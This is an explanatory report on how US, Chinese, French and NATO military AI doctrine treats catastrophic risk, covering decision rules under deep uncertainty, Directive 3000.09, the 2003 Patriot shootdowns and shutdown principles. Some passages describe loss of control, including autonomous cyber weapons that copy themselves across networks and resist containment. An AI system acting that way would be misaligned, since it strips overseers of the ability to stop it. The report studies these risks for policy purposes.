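# How national military AI strategies treat extreme and catastrophic risks under uncertainty

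## What counts as an extreme risk, and how to decide when its probability is unknown

Defence AI doctrine is the set of published strategies, directives and policies that guide a government's military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The United States issued its first directive on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, in 2012. Britain, China, Russia and other states have since published their own documents. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) found that many national defence strategies used ambitious language, but their practical focus seemed to be on easy gains in areas such as logistics and predictive maintenance.

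Some governments also write about extreme risks, which are possible events of low or unknown probability that would cause harm on a national or global scale. An existential risk is an extreme risk that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Governments disagree about which extreme risk deserves the most attention. Some worry about an unintended nuclear exchange or weapons that their own officers cannot stop, while others see a greater danger in falling behind a rival. Nobody can measure the probability of any of these events, so ministries have to write rules for military AI without knowing it.

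### The documents and how far they bind

A strategy sets out what a government wants from military AI and where money and staff should go. It creates no legal duties and a new minister can drop it, although officials who draft budgets tend to work from it. A directive is an order inside a ministry that officers and officials must obey unless they obtain a waiver, but the minister who can sign it can usually also rewrite or cancel it without a vote in the legislature. A policy statement, such as a list of ethical principles, publicly commits a ministry to a way of behaving. Its force depends on whether anyone turns it into directives, contract terms and test requirements.

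A statute binds the ministry until the legislature amends it. Some statutes on catastrophic risk call for study. The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which requires two senior officials to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, according to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*. The assessment covered six threats and hazards, including AI. Such an assessment documents a danger but does not determine what the armed forces may field.

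Diplomatic declarations are political commitments between governments, so a state that breaks one risks embarrassment but not a legal claim. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries affirmed that AI could do "catastrophic" harm. The declaration did not legally oblige any of them to change a weapons programme. Ministries also commission outside studies, such as the one RAND Europe wrote for Britain's Ministry of Defence, but these bind nobody. A warning about nuclear escalation in a directive therefore affects the officer who must approve a weapon quite differently from the same warning in a strategy or study.

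### How bad is extreme?

Researchers set the threshold for a catastrophe by convention, and their thresholds differ. Maas and colleagues start from an early definition by Bostrom and Cirkovic, under which 10,000 deaths might not amount to a global catastrophe and 10 million would. They set their own minimum at one million deaths, spread over several parts of the world, from one event or a linked series lasting minutes to a few years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses several million deaths, or severe disruption of the social and political order. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written for a study that Congress ordered, gives no death toll in its opening definition, which refers to incidents that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale".

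CNAS instead classifies events by whether governments can cope. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event threatens to overwhelm the response of every state. CNAS argues that defence officials should focus mainly on catastrophes, because they are less speculative than existential events and the AI capabilities that could cause them are closer to being developed.

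The threshold affects which weapons qualify. Maas and colleagues judged that autonomous weapons were unlikely to kill a million people in the near term, given what manufacturers could produce and at what cost. They rated the combination of AI with nuclear weapons as far more likely to do so. A war that killed 200,000 people in one country would fall below their threshold but would still count as an extreme risk, because extreme risks include harm on a national scale.

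### Routes to catastrophe

Military AI could contribute to a catastrophe in at least five ways.

- Accident. A system fails or an operator mishandles it, and the result is an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. Militaries try to catch such faults through testing and evaluation, the trials and checks by which they decide that a system works as intended and may be fielded.
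- Escalation at machine speed. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* links the spread of AI in military decisions to growing risks of miscalculation and unintended escalation. When both sides act faster, their leaders have less time to notice a mistake.
- Misuse by an adversary. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI could coach people without expertise through the steps of developing dangerous weapons, such as virulent malware.
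- New weapons of mass effect. Mitre's example is a cyber capability so good at finding weaknesses that its owner could disable an enemy's means of cyber retaliation in one strike; CNAS adds the faster production of biological weapons.
- Loss of control. This is a state in which the responsible people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* makes the case that autonomous cyber weapons deserve particular attention here, since they could copy themselves across networks and resist containment in ways that no physical weapon can.

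Several of these routes involve nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures used to warn of nuclear attack and to authorise and use nuclear weapons. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the integration of AI into these systems the most serious long-term risk of military AI. The worry is about strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate. AI can weaken it even if no machine launches a weapon. Mitre points out that rivals react to what they believe the other side can do, so a mistaken belief that an enemy is close to a decisive advantage could prompt a pre-emptive move.

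A catastrophe of this kind may have no single faulty part. Chin distinguishes harm caused by one system from harm that arises among several, where investigators cannot trace the cause to any one of them. He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on each other, small failures can combine into a disaster even though each component appears to work as intended. Two countries' warning systems could pass every national test and yet interact in ways that lead towards war, and neither ministry could discover this by testing only its own system.

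### When the probability is unknown

An engineer can estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse from the record of other bridges and well-tested physics. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay whose author generally favours quantifying uncertainty, argues that a personal estimate of 15% for an AI catastrophe differs in structure from the engineer's figure. The bridge collapse is a measurable risk, while the AI catastrophe is a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also applies the term to disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results. Disagreement about value matters a good deal in defence, where one official may regard a lost war as the worst outcome and another may regard a nuclear accident as worse.

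Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates randomness from ignorance with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. It could be as high as 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility, because only two sides are definitely blank. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance about the three unseen sides. An estimate of 1 in 3, based only on the sides you have seen, leaves out that ignorance.

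He then applies the same accounting to expert opinion. In one study, sceptics put the chance of an existential AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I), which together add up to one. The stated probability is C/(C+N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance will say "25%", and so will an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. A minister who hears only "25%" cannot tell whether the expert claims to understand the matter fully, like the first, or has almost no evidence either way and regards catastrophe as almost entirely plausible, like the second.

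Arithmetically, the sceptics and the concerned group could have held the same Belief in catastrophe and differed only over the evidence against it and how much they did not know. Lohn does not think they did, because the groups' reasons suggest that they weighed the case for catastrophe differently. He concedes that his method still requires experts to put numbers on things they do not know, and that the results depend on the rule for combining those numbers. For example, two experts might be 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and otherwise certain of safety. Their combined Plausibility of catastrophe is about 0.04 under Dempster's rule, which spreads their disagreement proportionally over the remaining answers, but 0.32 under Yager's rule, which counts the disagreement as ignorance. The method is better at showing what experts do not know than at producing a figure a defence ministry could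 act on.

### Three ways to decide

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A planner calculates it for each option and chooses the one with the lowest total. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar formula, familiar in national security work, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. This approach is attractive because it puts rare disasters and frequent nuisances on one scale and lets colleagues see and dispute the planner's assumptions.

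The standard objection to calculating expected loss is that it needs a probability nobody has. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters cannot extrapolate from past events, because human extinction through AI resembles none of them, and that no theory exists from which to deduce the odds. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues more broadly that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under such conditions. The arithmetic is also a problem, because a large enough harm will outweigh everything else in the sum even if its probability is minute. Defenders of expected loss can answer that a planner who refuses to write down a probability still acts as if it had some value, but hides that value from others.

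Minimax regret is a decision rule that does not require a single probability estimate. For each possible state of the world, the planner works out how much worse each option does than the best one. The planner then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. This suits deep uncertainty because the planner needs only a range of possible states. But the ends of that range determine the choice, however improbable they are, so whoever sets the range has great influence over the result.

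A precautionary decision-maker avoids an action that could plausibly lead to catastrophe until there is good evidence that it is safe, even if the probability of catastrophe hasn't been measured. The usual objection is that holding back could also lead to catastrophe. CNAS warns defence officials against fixating on worst cases at the expense of a technology that it considers strategically indispensable. The Federation of American Scientists notes that waiting for definitive evidence before acting may itself carry risks. Its concern is with safeguards, but the same argument could be used to justify putting a weapon into service quickly.

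### An invented example

Suppose a ministry has an AI system ready to field. If it waits a year, it can finish its tests and remove the accident risk, but there is a 2% chance that a rival will exploit the delay, causing a loss of 100. If it fields the system now, there is a chance p of an accident that causes a loss of 10,000. The experts agree only that p is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

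Waiting has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100, or 2. Fielding has an expected loss of 10,000 × p, which ranges from 0.1 to 100. The two are equal when p is 1 in 5,000. In the table, regret is an option's expected loss minus that of the better option.

| Chance of accident (p) | Expected loss, waiting | Expected loss, fielding now | Regret, waiting | Regret, fielding now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
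| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 98 |

A planner who goes by expected loss can't decide without an estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe. An expert who puts p at 1 in 10,000 would field the system and one who puts it at 1 in 1,000 would wait, and no record of past accidents can show which of them is right. The calculation is still somewhat useful, because it shows that anyone who fields the system now is betting that p is below 1 in 5,000.

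Under minimax regret, the planner waits, because the worst regret is 1.9 from waiting and 98 from fielding. This result depends on the top of the experts' probability range. Had they ruled out any probability above about 1 in 2,600, the worst regret from fielding would have fallen below 1.9, and the planner would have fielded the system. Under a precautionary rule, the planner also waits, because only fielding can lead to the loss of 10,000.

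Now suppose that delay could also lead to a loss of 10,000, because a rival that moved first might win a decisive war. If the probability of that loss is still 2%, waiting has an expected loss of 200, twice the worst figure for fielding. Fielding therefore has the lower expected loss at every p in the range, so minimax regret favours it too. Precaution no longer favours either option, because both could lead to a loss of 10,000. Minimax regret would switch to fielding once the loss from delay passed about 2,500, a quarter of the loss from an accident.

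Both versions use the same weapon and the same range for p, so the choice of which outcome counts as the catastrophe can determine the answer before anyone has estimated the chance of an accident. American officials have more recently judged delay to be the greater risk, as the second version assumes. A critic would question the 2%. A small setback might well have that chance in a given year, but a single year's delay is presumably much less likely to cause a decisive defeat. If both disasters are assigned a loss of 10,000, the choice depends on which is more likely, and nobody has measured either probability.

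### Four questions for every doctrine

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* advises policymakers to ask anyone proposing an AI policy what kind of risk they have in mind and what evidence would change their view. Readers can compare national doctrines by asking four similar questions.

1. Which extreme outcome does the government name? It may be an accidental nuclear war, a loss of control, defeat by a rival, or none at all.
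2. Where does the government locate the source of the danger: in the adversary, in its own systems, or in the interaction between them? Better testing at home can deal with faults in a ministry's own systems, but it cannot show how a rival's systems will respond.
3. How does the government handle uncertainty? It may offer a probability, plan for a range of cases, hold back until it has evidence of safety, or treat speed as the safer course without giving a reason.
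4. What rule follows, whom does it bind, and who can waive it?

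## Rules against accidental attacks by autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2018

On 21 November 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon official, led the working group that drafted the directive, according to The New York Times. The directive addresses unintended engagements by US weapons. Much of the debate over the next six years concerned whether rules against individual mistakes would also prevent very large ones.

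### What the directive requires

The directive's stated aim is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. Testing and training make failures less likely, and other rules limit the harm from a failure. A weapon must complete its attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. The directive defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, human error, jamming, enemy cyber attacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

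The rules apply from design through use, and to both lethal and non-lethal force. They do not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed drones, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

The directive is best known for requiring that the people who command and operate a weapon be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area, knowing what it will attack there, could arguably meet the standard.

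The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that appears only when a system meets a complex environment. After any change to the system, they must check that its safety features still work. For the most novel weapons, the standard of testing must match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or loss of control. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate, so officials must judge how much testing is enough.

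Those novel weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. Three groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks under human supervision, so long as they do not select people as targets;
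- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary may waive every requirement of the senior review except the legal one if there is an urgent military need. Such a need is most likely to arise during a war, when an enemy will also be trying hardest to make the weapon fail.

Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, objected that the directive presumes the United States will develop and use autonomous weapons, at a time when campaigners wanted a broad ban. He is right that the directive sets out a procedure for approving these weapons and does not generally prohibit them. The Department of Defense reissued the directive in January 2023.

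### The Patriot shootdowns

The accidents that critics of autonomous weapons cite most often involved the Patriot, an American air defence system, during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, nine years before the directive. The Patriot uses radar to track and classify approaching objects. It can wait for an operator's approval before firing or, in automatic mode, fire without it. During the invasion, crews used it to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

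Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery's crew. The battery sent a coded signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the many contributory factors that the British inquiry found. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were far too broad for Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode. Its communications equipment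 was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures when it shot down the jet. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the inquiry to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

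On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic mode, and it fired at once. The Patriot's missile may then have locked on to the nearby jet. Central Command concluded instead that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but nobody was killed.

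A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, so friendly aircraft could have come into their view millions of times, and even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The task force blamed largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks that never came, and called for more operator control.

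Directive 3000.09 would have dealt with part of this. It requires clear feedback on what the system is doing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown if Scharre's account is correct. The directive's senior review probably would not have applied. The crew approved the shot at the Tornado, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous in that mode, and an automatic battery defending a base under supervision seems to fall within the second exemption.

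### Why failures could spread

Scharre wrote his 2016 report after leaving government for the think tank CNAS. He argued that autonomous weapons carry a different kind of risk from weapons that wait for human approval, even if they fail less often. He measured this risk by damage potential, the harm a faulty weapon could do before somebody corrects it. That harm depends on the weapon's explosive power, how much ammunition it carries, how far and fast it operates, and how long a person takes to step in.

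He compares several weapons that attack enemy radars, and supposes that they all have a fault that makes them mistake friendly objects for targets. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target its operator has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong one. The Harpy, a single-use drone, can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can destroy only one wrong target. A hypothetical reusable drone with several missiles could search for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. If that drone needed its operator's approval before each shot, the operator could stop it after the first mistake.

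The last comparison draws on Perrow's theory of normal accidents, especially the idea of tight coupling, where one failure sets off the next before anyone can react. In Scharre's view, a person who approves each shot can interrupt this chain of failures, much as circuit breakers halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

He also worries that identical weapons running identical software could all make the same mistake at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. An enemy who learned how to cause the fault could trigger it across the whole fleet. Scharre therefore wants militaries to add up the damage that every weapon of one type could do if they all failed together.

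More testing helps, but Scharre thinks it can't remove the problem. Rigorous testing has reduced errors in some software to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at that rate it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless. Estimates of rare failures are also poor. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions after the first, which suggests that the engineers' estimate was more accurate.

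### An invented fleet

If a drone attacks the wrong target once in every 10,000 sorties, a fleet that flies 1,000 sorties a day will make this mistake once every ten days on average.

Each sortie has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding a misfire. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one misfire in a day of 1,000 sorties is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, and the chance of two or more is under 0.5%. Suppose instead that a shared software flaw makes every drone misfire on 1 day in 10,000, and that none misfires on any other day. The average is still 0.1 misfires a day (1,000 misfires divided by 10,000 days).

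| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average misfires per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one misfire in a day | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of a full year without a misfire | practically nil | 96% |
| Misfires on a day when the flaw appears | usually 1 | 1,000 |

The fleet with the shared flaw looks much safer for most of its life. In a 100-day trial, the ministry would expect ten misfires from the first fleet and would have a 99% chance of seeing none from the second. Officials who relied on that trial could field the more dangerous fleet because they believed it was safer.

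The shared flaw is more dangerous if harm grows faster than the number of misfires. If 1,000 misfires do 1,000 times the harm of one, both fleets have the same expected loss. But 1,000 attacks on one day could look like the start of a war, while one attack every ten days probably would not. To take an arbitrary example, if harm grew with the square of the number of misfires, the expected loss would be about 0.11 units a day for the first fleet and 100 for the second.

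The example also shows how much a person with a stop button can help. If the 1,000 sorties are spread evenly over 24 hours and a commander can ground the fleet within an hour of the first misfire, the bad day is limited to about 42 misfires. If the drones are all in the air together and nobody can recall them, the button is useless. Real fleets would fall between these extremes, since some faults come from worn parts in one aircraft and others from code in all of them.

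### Several militaries at once

A country can test its own autonomous weapons but not its rivals'. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, addresses this problem in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), which covers synthetic biology as well as AI and autonomous systems. He accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek technological superiority, but argues that superiority doesn't make it secure. Superiority may deter attacks, but "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

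Danzig expects American success in the technology race to increase the risk of losing control, because new technology spreads. Other countries usually acquire it soon after its inventor does, and he expects many of them to spend less on safety. As more militaries field complex systems, those systems also interact more often and in more ways. He says nobody can reliably estimate how much this increases the risk.

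Scharre's closest real example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Automated trading programs at least made the fall worse. Rival firms keep their algorithms secret from each other, so none could have tested how its own would react to the others. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Scharre points out that no regulator can halt a war, and he warns of a "flash war" that unfolds faster than the people in charge can respond.

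Scharre wants to keep a human operator wherever communications allow, while Danzig considers the benefit small and declining. The Tornado case seems to support Danzig, because the Patriot crew had the final decision, a minute to make it and no good reason to doubt their screen. Scharre answers that people could at least halt the system after each mistake. This is only partly convincing, since the second Patriot shootdown came less than two weeks after the first, although crews had by then put their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing.

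Danzig's remedies go beyond what a weapons directive can cover. He wants the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to design systems that recover well from failure. He also wants the United States to help its opponents keep control of their systems through agreed reporting, common contingency plans and treaties.

### Replies

Many supporters of autonomous weapons argue that autonomy removes human error. Scharre accepts much of this, noting that autopilots have made flying safer, that precision-guided weapons have reduced civilian deaths, and that people commit atrocities on purpose as well as by mistake. He cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban would be premature. An autonomous weapon might well make fewer mistakes than a soldier, but a fleet of weapons with a shared flaw could still do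 more harm. In the invented fleet, if harm grows with the square of the number of misfires, weapons with a shared flaw would need a failure rate about 900 times lower to be as safe as weapons that fail independently.

Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy, whereas each new soldier has to learn from scratch. According to Scharre, the US Army corrected the problems behind the Patriot shootdowns. But this advantage depends on someone acting on the fault. The Defense Science Board found that the military's main identification system had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and could not explain why nobody had fixed it.

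Some organisations run dangerous machinery with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 no submarine certified under the programme had been lost. This is probably the best evidence against the view that serious accidents are inevitable. Scharre doubts that the same discipline could extend to every autonomous weapon in every service and country, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

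Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that going without them is dangerous. A salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can approve each shot, and at least 30 countries already have defences that can fire without such approval while people supervise. Scharre accepts the case for these defences, but he is less sure that anyone needs fully autonomous weapons for attack, because an operator in a nearby aircraft could often approve targets over a short-range link that resists jamming.

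*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no AI arms race, but it accepts that the mere belief in one could lead militaries to skimp on testing.

### What the directive leaves out

The 2012 directive never uses the word "escalation." Its definition of an unintended engagement includes damage to people and objects, and would cover a drone that sank a foreign patrol boat by mistake, but the directive doesn't ask reviewers to consider how the other government might respond. Scharre describes an armed autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis, which might attack a lawful target when no commander wanted to start shooting. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* adds that small or stealthy autonomous weapons could make a disarming surprise attack easier. Testing wouldn't reduce that danger, because it would exist even if every weapon worked perfectly.

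The directive also barely covers systems that advise but do not fire. It applies to software that points out possible targets to an operator only when that software is part of a weapon system. It does not cover a separate program that ranks targets for a headquarters or warns a commander that an attack is coming. Yet the Tornado's crew died because soldiers believed a computer's false warning, and a false warning to a head of government could do far more harm.

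## The first national strategies and the risk of falling behind, 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021, several governments and NATO published their first general AI strategies, which extended to the planning and advisory software that Directive 3000.09 barely covers. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national plan in July 2017. The US Department of Defense wrote an AI strategy in 2018 and released a summary. France's defence ministry published a report in 2019, and NATO agreed a strategy in 2021. All four express concern about losing ground to rivals, but the Chinese, American and NATO texts contain far less about the chance that a government's own systems might start or widen a war.

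### What the governments feared

China's State Council wrote its AI plan to build what DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders as a "first-mover advantage". It warned that the major developed countries were trying to seize the initiative, and admitted that China still trailed them in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. By 2030 it wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. Most of the plan concerns industry and public services such as schools, hospitals and courts. In a short passage on defence, the State Council promised AI support for command, war-gaming and equipment but mentioned no dangers.

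The US Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* described the same contest from the American side, warning that Chinese and Russian investments threatened to erode US military advantages. It said "the costs of not implementing this strategy are clear" and listed four: outdated systems that could no longer defend the country, weaker cohesion among allies, less access to markets and so a lower standard of living, and growing challenges to free societies. It stated that failure to adopt AI "will" have these results, but gave no probability, time span or explanation of how the decline would happen. Losing the means of national defence would certainly count as an extreme risk. The other three costs sound more like a slow decline, which a later government might have time to reverse.

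The French ministry went further, describing a race in which "tout décrochage serait irrémédiable" (any country that fell behind could never catch up), according to Theatrum Belli's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la défense* (2019). This matters for the decision rules because a planner should usually do more to avoid an irreversible loss. But the damage from a nuclear war is also irreversible, so planners can't rank the two dangers by irreversibility alone. The ministry added that AI was a means of carrying out the armed forces' missions, not an end in itself, and that the armed forces must strictly respect the laws of war and not expose soldiers needlessly.

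NATO's defence ministers agreed an AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). A day earlier, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had spoken of "authoritarian regimes racing to develop new technologies", according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In the strategy's public summary, NATO called AI an unprecedented chance to strengthen its technological edge, and warned that AI would also "escalate the speed of the threats we face".

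### Accidents and escalation

The American summary runs to 17 pages. The word "accidents" occurs twice, both times on the page about ethics and safety, and "escalation" and "nuclear" never occur. The US Department of Defense promised to fund research into systems with "a lower risk of accidents". It also promised an open international dialogue on AI safety to reduce the chance of "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". It said it would consider "emergent effects", which arise when two or more systems interact, but did not specify whose systems. This was the closest it came to addressing the danger that rival systems might trigger each other.

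Elsewhere in the summary, the department encouraged its staff to learn "by failing quickly, early, and on a small scale". This is sensible for software that orders spare parts, one of the department's planned uses. It works less well for a rare flaw shared by a whole fleet, because small early trials would probably miss it.

The State Council's plan called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, according to DigiChina's translation. It also called for an early-warning mechanism for AI security and for evaluations of AI products that would consider their complexity, risk and uncertainty. The closest it came to addressing loss of control was a proposal to study "robot alienation" with other countries. It did not define the term, which suggests machines that no longer serve their makers' purposes. Among the risks, it gave priority to the effect on jobs in the near term and on social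 ethics in the long term. It mentioned nuclear technology only in connection with power stations.

NATO saw most of the danger as coming from its adversaries. It expected some of them to exploit defects in allied AI and wanted security audits to "stress-test" systems against such interference. It also feared that hostile states would use disinformation to make the public distrust military AI. The summary does not mention nuclear weapons or unintended escalation, although three NATO members are nuclear-armed.

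Some of these omissions may come from decisions about what to publish. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that NATO's full strategy isn't public, and the American text is also only a summary. The classified versions may cover nuclear risks in more detail. But rivals could read only the public versions, which contained a good deal about competition and almost nothing about how to avoid an accidental war.

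None of these governments quantified any extreme risk. The Americans treated the harms of delay as certain and accidents as a subject for research. The Chinese and NATO texts include promises to assess risks but no level of risk at which a project must stop.

### The power to switch a system off

In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025, *Code, Command, and Conflict*). Governability is the most relevant to extreme risks because it requires developers to look for unintended consequences in advance and build in a way to deactivate the system. The principles apply to AI in general, so a program that advises a headquarters has to meet them even if the weapons directive doesn't cover it.

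NATO adopted much the same idea a year later as one of its own six principles. People must be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" of allied systems, and to disengage or deactivate any system that shows "unintended behaviour". A system is therefore governable only if a person or monitoring program can notice that it is misbehaving and somebody can then stop it before it does serious harm. For example, an operator who sees a patrol drone turn towards the wrong ship can stop it if the radio link still works.

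Several of the routes to catastrophe do not fit this pattern:

- A weapon designed to return fire at once may turn a small clash into a battle while working exactly as its makers intended. There is no unintended behaviour to detect.
- Two countries' systems may provoke each other. Each government can switch off only its own, and may be afraid to do so first.
- A false warning may persuade a leader to order an attack. Deactivating the warning software afterwards will not bring the missiles back.
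- A cyber weapon that has copied itself onto other networks may keep running after its operators shut down the original.
- An error may take effect too quickly. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado did not know that anything was wrong.

Switching off a system can also be dangerous. An air defence crew that does so during a raid has no protection until the system is back on, so a commander may reasonably hesitate even after seeing a fault.

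In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended an earlier version of the American principle that called for a means of deactivating systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department's final version refers only to "unintended behavior". That phrase is broad enough to include escalation, but it gives testers no particular reason to look for it.

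The effects of the principles depend largely on who enforces them. NATO promised "appropriate" risk or impact assessments before it deployed AI, and called its principles a baseline for allies, some of which already had their own. In October 2022 it set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO (2022) describes as a forum for allies that helps to put the principles into practice. The board has a weaker role than the American officials who must approve a novel autonomous weapon.

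NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, as DailyAI's *NATO releases a revised AI strategy to combat threats* (2024) reported. In its summary, NATO said it was now vital to use generative AI and similar technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". It also called the safety concerns about emerging AI "significant, particularly for military use". NATO was asking for quick adoption before its alliance-wide testing system was complete, since it listed the system's main elements among the outcomes it still hoped to achieve. It kept the six principles and said that adoption must follow them.

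The revised strategy also recommends "alternative scenario planning", which suits deep uncertainty, but the public summary does not describe any scenario of accidental war. NATO discussed the dangers of disinformation and other information operations in the most detail, because it thought they could affect elections and demoralise armed forces. NATO's announcement presents these as a new concern in the 2024 text.

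### An American commission takes up escalation

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, dealt with escalation much more directly. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the unchecked spread of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons could lead to unintended escalation and make crises less stable. They wrote that weapons might fail or interact on the battlefield in untested ways, that people or machines might misread an opponent's signals, and that faster fighting would leave less time to calm a crisis.

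They were less worried about American weapons than about other countries'. They judged that the Department of Defense's existing procedures could produce safe and reliable systems, but found little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous ones. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify it and partly because they did not expect Russia or China to honour it.

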